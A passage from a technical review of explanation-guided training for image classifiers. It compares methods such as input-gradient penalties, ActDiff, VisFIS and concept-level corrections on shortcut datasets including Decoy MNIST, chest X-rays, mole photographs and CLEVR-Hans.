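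Ross and colleagues deliberately train candidate models that rely on different pixels. They train one model and, in each training image, mark the pixels whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. They then train another model with a penalty on the marked pixels, mark the pixels it uses too, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert inspects the resulting models and selects one.

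On Decoy MNIST, a single round restored normal test accuracy, although nobody had marked the grey squares. In some later rounds, models began using the squares again. The procedure also penalises legitimate evidence if an earlier model used it, so an expert still has to choose between the candidate models. Testing them on images without the suspected shortcut would guide that choice better than the maps alone.

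### What each method needs

The table compares what the methods require and where they act. The second column refers only to gradients that the guidance itself requires, since every neural network needs gradients for ordinary training.

| Method | Needs extra gradients? | What the expert supplies | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | Yes, with respect to the pixels and then the weights | Marks on irrelevant pixels | Explanation |
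| LIME or KernelSHAP penalty | Yes, from the altered copies | Marks on relevant or irrelevant regions | Explanation |
| Learned explainer in the loss | Yes, through a link to the classifier | A rationale for the penalty, but nothing for training the explainer | Explanation |
| Saadallah's SHAP penalties | Yes, though the paper does not explain how it gets them | Nothing | Explanation |
| CAIPI | No | Correct labels and marks on wrong evidence | Data |
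| Keeping or removing marked evidence | No | An outline of the relevant evidence | Data |
| Choosing among models | No, unless a gradient penalty creates the candidates | A judgement of each model's explanations | Choice of model |

Expert time may limit these methods more than computing power does. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) notes that methods based on human marks are hard to scale because annotation is costly, but that methods without such marks may rely on regions with no clear meaning. Marking only some of the images can help. On a simple dataset of coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. However, the irrelevant pixels in that dataset were in the same place in every image. Ink can appear anywhere around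 a mole, so a dermatologist would probably have to mark more images.

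## Whether guided training changes what a model relies on

When training penalises a classifier's explanations, the penalty can fall because the classifier uses different evidence or because it produces a different explanation map from the same evidence. A developer who uses one of the methods in the last section to stop a classifier from relying on ink beside a mole therefore needs several measurements to find out whether it worked.

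| Outcome | How to measure it on the mole photographs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without the shortcut | Test on photographs in which ink is equally common beside benign and malignant moles |
| Reliance on the intended evidence | Compare accuracy on copies that show only the mole and copies that show only the ink |
| Plausibility | Calculate how much of the attribution falls inside the mole's outline |
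| Faithfulness | Hide the highest-scoring regions and check whether the prediction changes |

Only the classifier's accuracy on images without the shortcut and its reliance on the shortcut show whether training corrected it. The faithfulness of its explanation map does not, because a faithful map of an uncorrected classifier would highlight the ink it uses as a shortcut.

### Clothes on unrelated backgrounds

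Dembinsky and colleagues measured all four outcomes on pictures they built, so they knew where the evidence and the shortcut were. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale product images, onto photographs from CIFAR-10, and trained networks to name the item. Each training set of 20,000 pictures contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the main test set it matched in only 10% of pictures, which is chance level for ten kinds of clothing.

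They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives from the previous section, which keep or remove the marked evidence, here the clothing. They also tested two objectives that act on the input gradient. The invariance objective penalised the share of the gradient outside the clothing, and the alignment objective rewarded similarity between the gradient map and the clothing's outline.

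| Objective | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Reliance on the clothing | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Clearest increase | Modest gains | Often lower for ResNet18 |
| Uncertainty | Rarely better | No reliable change | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | Average gains of at most 1.6 points | Small, inconsistent changes | Average gains of up to 14 points | Higher in some settings |

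The objectives that improved the maps most helped the classifier little. The largest improvement in the classifier came from an objective that improved the maps only slightly.

The reliance score is the accuracy on clothing-only pictures minus the accuracy on shortcut-only pictures. A network that recognised 40% of items from the clothing alone and 90% from the shortcut alone would score −50 points. ResNet18 with ordinary training had a negative score at every strength of the corner square, so it did learn to rely on the shortcut as intended. Sufficiency shifted the score towards the clothing for corner squares and for backgrounds that matched 95% of the time. It helped much less with the colour tint, because the tint remains visible in clothing-only pictures.

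None of the objectives helped noticeably when the training pictures had no shortcut. Where they did help, accuracy often fell on test pictures that contained the same shortcut as the training set. This drop is expected, because the classifier has stopped using a cue that still works on those pictures, but a developer with only ordinary test data would probably reject the better classifier.

In the main analysis, the researchers also avoided this problem by trying five weights for each objective and reporting the one with the highest accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts. The reported gains are therefore somewhat optimistic. Developers often can't choose a weight this way, because they can't build such a test set without knowing about the shortcut.

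Faithfulness did not follow any of the other outcomes. When they trained ResNet18 with all the objectives together on pictures whose corner square matched 95% of the time, accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved, but faithfulness fell for the explanation methods they tested. Their measure removes pixels in order of attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and checks at each step whether the predicted class survives. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the class survives step $i$ when the highest-scoring pixels go first and 0 if it doesn't, and let $K_i$ be the same when the lowest-scoring pixels go first. With $n$ steps, the score is

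$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(K_i - H_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3.$$

The weight $w_i$ falls at each step, so with 20 steps the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first. Before guided training, the maps could score well by marking the square the network used. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training then shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network, so the new maps understated how much the network still relied on the square.

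### How a map can improve more than the classifier

The invariance penalty shows how this can happen. If $\xi_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin \text{clothing}} |\xi_i|}{\sum_i |\xi_i|}.$$

Suppose the gradients add up to 0.4 on the corner square and 0.4 on the clothing, so the penalty is 0.5. Training could lower it to 0.2 by raising the clothing's total to 1.6 and leaving the square's at 0.4. The classifier would then be more sensitive to small changes in the clothing, but just as sensitive as before to small changes in the square.

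The main measure of plausibility is the share of the attribution that falls inside the clothing. For a gradient map, this share is one minus the penalty, so it would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in this example. A large gain therefore shows mainly that the optimisation reduced the penalty. The match isn't exact in the study, because the maps explained the correct class during training and the predicted class during testing.

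Even a gradient of zero on the square wouldn't prove that the classifier ignores it. The output could stay the same when the square fades slightly and change completely when it disappears.

LIME, SHAP and occlusion are a harder test because they hide whole regions and weren't used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues ran LIME with 256 masks and SHAP with 512, on about 32 superpixels per picture. Plausibility improved less, and less consistently, for these maps than for the gradient-based ones. This fits the small changes in behaviour they measured directly. But some of the difference may come from the explainers, since a superpixel that crosses the edge of the clothing puts part of its score outside the outline regardless of what the network relies on.

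### Chest X-rays from different hospitals and views

Results on real X-rays are similar, but there the classifier can also improve while its maps get worse. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built two tasks with known shortcuts. In one, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart, and the hospital collection an X-ray came from predicted the answer 90% of the time in training. In the other, they had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The test sets reversed both relationships.

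The rationale was a circle that left out the edges of the image for the heart task, and boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia. The researchers compared several ways of using it:

- Shuffling trains the network on copies in which the pixels outside the rationale are in random order.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the whole X-ray and for a shuffled copy.
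- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those activations apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class outputs outside the rationale.
- The input-gradient penalty is Ross and colleagues' loss from the previous section.

The table gives the AUROC on the test set and the overlap (IoU) between the rationale and the integrated-gradients map, averaged over ten training runs.

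| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from far below chance to 0.68 but lowered the overlap from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had one of the highest overlaps but performed no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. Shuffling had the highest AUROC there, but a much lower overlap. Across all training runs on real X-rays, the researchers found no positive relationship between overlap and AUROC.

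ActDiff has an advantage over a gradient penalty because it compares two very different versions of an image, while a gradient penalty only tests tiny changes. If the activations were identical for both versions, the prediction would be too, and the background couldn't affect it.

On the heart task, an ordinary network trained on data without the hospital shortcut reached an AUROC of 0.93, so even the best method recovered less than a third of the AUROC lost to the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the networks may have found misleading features inside the rationale. This is especially likely for the pneumonia task, because the direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders and torso.

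Guidance could also hurt performance. On data without a shortcut, ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. GradMask changed it by at most 0.01.

The title's conclusion, that heat maps may mislead people who are diagnosing a failing model, seems fair for these maps and tasks. The study doesn't show that faithful maps would mislead them, because it compared the maps only with the rationale. The researchers also acknowledge that they used small samples and extreme shifts. They chose settings and stopping points on validation data where the shortcut was already reversed, which gives these methods the same unrealistic help as in the clothing study.

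### Whether the human marks matter

An improvement after guided training doesn't prove that the human marks caused it, because hiding random parts of images can also make a network more robust. Shrestha and colleagues found that earlier methods for visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about pictures, worked just as well with random marks. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) therefore included random marks as a control in *VisFIS*.

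VisFIS combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. It works with boxes around detected objects instead of pixels. The main tests used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions and exact marks on the relevant objects. The shifted test set had a different mix of question types, so patterns learned from the wording of questions were less useful.

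| Training | Accuracy, usual questions | Accuracy, shifted questions | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 17.3 |
| Alignment only | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency only | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |

Plausibility here is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human marks, multiplied by 100. Full VisFIS with random marks reached only 33.3% on the shifted questions, so the real marks mattered. Hiding objects at random, which needs no marks, could account for 2.3 of the 7.0 points that full VisFIS gained over ordinary training. The researchers chose their settings on data with the usual questions, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen the shift in advance.

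Accurate marks helped the sufficiency objective but apparently not the invariance penalty on irrelevant objects. When Ying and colleagues gave random marks only to the sufficiency objective, accuracy on the shifted questions fell to 36.7%, which eliminated the whole gain. When they gave random marks only to the invariance penalty, accuracy was 44.2%, slightly higher than with the real marks.

Alignment did much better here than in the clothing study, possibly because a box around an object is a more meaningful unit than a pixel. Another possible reason is that the misleading cue was in the questions, so making the model pay more attention to the right object may have been enough to weaken the cue's influence.

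The full method also made explanations less plausible than ordinary training did, despite including an objective meant to increase plausibility. To understand why, the researchers looked at about four million individual predictions. Among highly faithful explanations, the most plausible ones accompanied a correct answer about 90% of the time and the least plausible ones about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. We would expect this pattern if models answer correctly when they use the right objects and only faithful maps show whether they do, but a correlation can't establish the cause.

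Measures of reliance were less useful for predicting a model's accuracy on the shifted questions. Across models, accuracy on the usual questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted ones, and adding three measures based on keeping or hiding the marked objects did not improve the prediction. These measures can show whether a model uses the marked objects, but they don't replace a test on shifted data.

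### When the shortcut has its own place

Guided training has succeeded most clearly on images where the shortcut and the evidence are in different places. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, using ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased samples) of 99%, which was suspiciously high for a hard task. Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was using the agar, the gel the discs lay on.

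The researchers marked the agar as irrelevant and retrained with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. They then replaced the background of the test images with a uniform spectrum.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
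| Average spectrum of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average spectrum of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the last replacement, the ordinary network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still worked. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, because the test alters the suspected shortcut and leaves the leaf intact. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, either because it still used some cue in the background or because the uniform background differed from those it was trained on. The penalty was less successful on the ordinary colour images, where the network still based some decisions on the background.

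Their example with everyday photographs is weaker evidence that guided training changes what a model relies on. A network recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. After retraining, Grad-CAM no longer marked the tag, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy may have fallen because the network stopped relying on the tag, or because retraining damaged something else. Pasting the tag into photographs without horses would have helped to show whether the network still relied on it.

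*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) applies an explanation method called contextual decomposition to skin images. The method splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part that comes from everything else, and carries both forward to the final scores. The loss penalises any difference between the group's contribution to those scores and a target chosen by the user. Calculating the contribution takes only a forward pass, so training avoids the gradients of gradients that an input-gradient penalty requires.

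About half of the benign lesions in the collection had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. A program identified the patches as superpixels whose colour differed from that of the surrounding skin, and the target importance for each patch was zero. The table gives results for test images without patches.

| Training | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
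| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The penalty helped, but leaving out the affected images gave most of the same improvement. Unlike leaving them out, the penalty keeps the benign examples among them. The input-gradient penalty did badly, but the comparison isn't quite fair because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try fewer settings for it.

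The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a melanoma with a patch beside it, because the collection had none. Good results on images without patches don't show how the network would respond to a patch. Pasting patches into images of malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, would test this directly.

### When the shortcut is a property of the evidence

Rieger and colleagues also compared their method with two others on two datasets of handwritten digits, where they could vary the kind of shortcut while keeping the task the same. The shortcut in DecoyMNIST is the grey squares in the corners. In ColorMNIST it is colour, as each digit has its own colour in training and the test set inverts the colours. The figures are accuracies on the test images.

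| Training | Patch in a corner | Colour of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected-gradients penalty | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.2% | 31.0% |

Expected gradients are a fast estimate of integrated gradients. All three penalties corrected the network's reliance on the patch, but none came close to correcting its reliance on colour. The network reached 10.0% only by giving the same answer for every image, so that figure isn't a partial success. The contextual decomposition penalty did better because it can treat single pixels differently from groups. A single pixel reveals a digit's colour but not its shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups.

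Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) explain in *Right for the Right Concept* why marking regions can't correct this kind of mistake. Their network classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour that nines had in training. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit, which is where a person would look. If a user marks the background as irrelevant, the penalty is small from the start and barely changes the network. If the user marks the digit as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the network from using its shape as well as its colour. Users can't mark a region in a way that makes the network use the digit but ignore its colour, for the same reason that a region map couldn't distinguish the earlier colour and texture classifiers.

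Their solution is a model that first turns a picture into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. A second part predicts the class from the table. Integrated gradients give each cell of the table a score, and a user can mark a cell or a whole column as irrelevant. The explanation loss is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \lambda\sum_i r(A_i^{v}, \hat e_i^{h}) + (1-\lambda)\sum_i r(A_i^{s}, \hat e_i^{g}),$$

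where $A_i^v$ contains the user's marks on image $i$, $A_i^s$ contains the marks on its table, and $\hat e_i^h$ and $\hat e_i^g$ are the matching explanations. The function $r$ measures disagreement, for example with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

To test this, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with several objects. One class, for example, might require a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in its training scenes is grey. A high score in the colour column can show that the cube's colour matters, which a heat map that is bright on the cube can't. The user can then instruct the model to "never use colour" for one image, one class or the whole dataset. They report that these explanations revealed shortcuts that heat maps alone could not, and that the corrections reduced the model's reliance on them.

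This works only if the model has a column for the property at fault. An ordinary image classifier has no such column, and a photograph of a mole is much harder to turn into a table than a scene of cubes and cylinders. As with a concept bottleneck, the "shape" column might also contain some information about colour. Telling the model never to use colour would also be a mistake for melanoma, because variation in colour is one of the signs dermatologists look for. The correction would have to distinguish the colour of the lesion from a tint caused by the camera, for example.

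When the property a model should ignore is already known, changing the training data may be simpler than guided training. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the digits to grey would solve ColorMNIST completely. Giving each mole photograph a random overall tint would weaken a camera's tint as a shortcut while preserving most colour differences within the lesion.

### A pathologist's judgement in model selection

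Expert judgement can also affect training through the choice of settings. Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*. They wanted to predict the genetic subtype of breast cancers from images of tissue slides. A network first coloured each slide by tissue type, such as carcinoma or fat, and a pathologist corrected 19 of the coloured images. Classifiers then predicted the subtype from the coloured images.

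The corrections improved the colouring, but the classifiers performed poorly. The pathologist then pointed out areas the classifiers should focus on, but this didn't help either. Finally, he assessed LIME maps of the classifiers' predictions. The researchers used his assessments to look for the causes of mistakes and to tune the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training). They wanted the model with the best explanations as well as the best performance.

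They report more interpretable models but still describe the classification results as suboptimal. This selects for plausibility, as does choosing among trained models by their maps. If none of the candidate classifiers is accurate, the one with the most sensible maps isn't necessarily using better evidence.

The task may also have been a poor match for this kind of help. Pathologists diagnose from the appearance of tissue, but these subtypes are defined by gene activity, and the usual laboratory stains don't predict them perfectly. The pathologist may not have known which areas reveal the subtype, if any do. The dataset was also small and uneven, with just over 1,000 images, almost half of them from one subtype. Only one pathologist took part, so it's unknown whether another would have preferred the same settings.

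### LIME and SHAP as training signals

Very little of this evidence comes from training with LIME or SHAP in the loss. Dembinsky and colleagues guided training with the input gradient and used LIME and SHAP only to examine the trained networks. Viviano and colleagues used gradients, activations and altered images, and Schramowski and colleagues used a gradient penalty at an internal layer in their plant experiment.

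Ying and colleagues tried SHAP in the loss in a small experiment to choose an explanation method for VisFIS. They used only the alignment objective and measured accuracy on the usual CLEVR-XAI questions. SHAP gave 71.05% with two extra passes through the network per example, and 71.18% with 15 or 30. The plain input gradient gave 71.03% with one extra pass, and expected gradients gave 71.80% with two. On this evidence SHAP isn't worth the extra computation, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a shortcut disappears.

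It also tested a very rough form of SHAP, which saved time by varying only as many boxes as there were passes and hiding the rest. Each scene had 15 boxes, so with two passes, 13 were always hidden and the scores described the model's behaviour on an almost empty scene. With 15 passes, all the boxes could vary, but 15 masks are very few for estimating 15 scores.

Even with 1,000 samples per explanation, SHAP was among the least faithful methods in their tests. Hiding the objects it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by only 2.9 points on average, compared with 22.4 for a method that scores each object by showing it alone. A thousand samples should be ample for 15 boxes, so the result may reflect details of the implementation. The researchers didn't try SHAP in the full VisFIS loss.

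The evidence for LIME is more indirect. CAIPI uses LIME only to collect a user's corrections, and its main image test did not use LIME. In the breast cancer study, a person looked at LIME maps and the researchers adjusted settings. None of the studies in this section put LIME's coefficients into the loss of an image classifier and then tested the classifier without the shortcut.

The amount of computation is one likely reason. In the clothing study, adding LIME with 256 masks to the loss would require about 410 million extra evaluations for a full 80-epoch run. That would take nearly five days at 1,000 pictures per second, and the study trained each guided network with five weights and five random starts.
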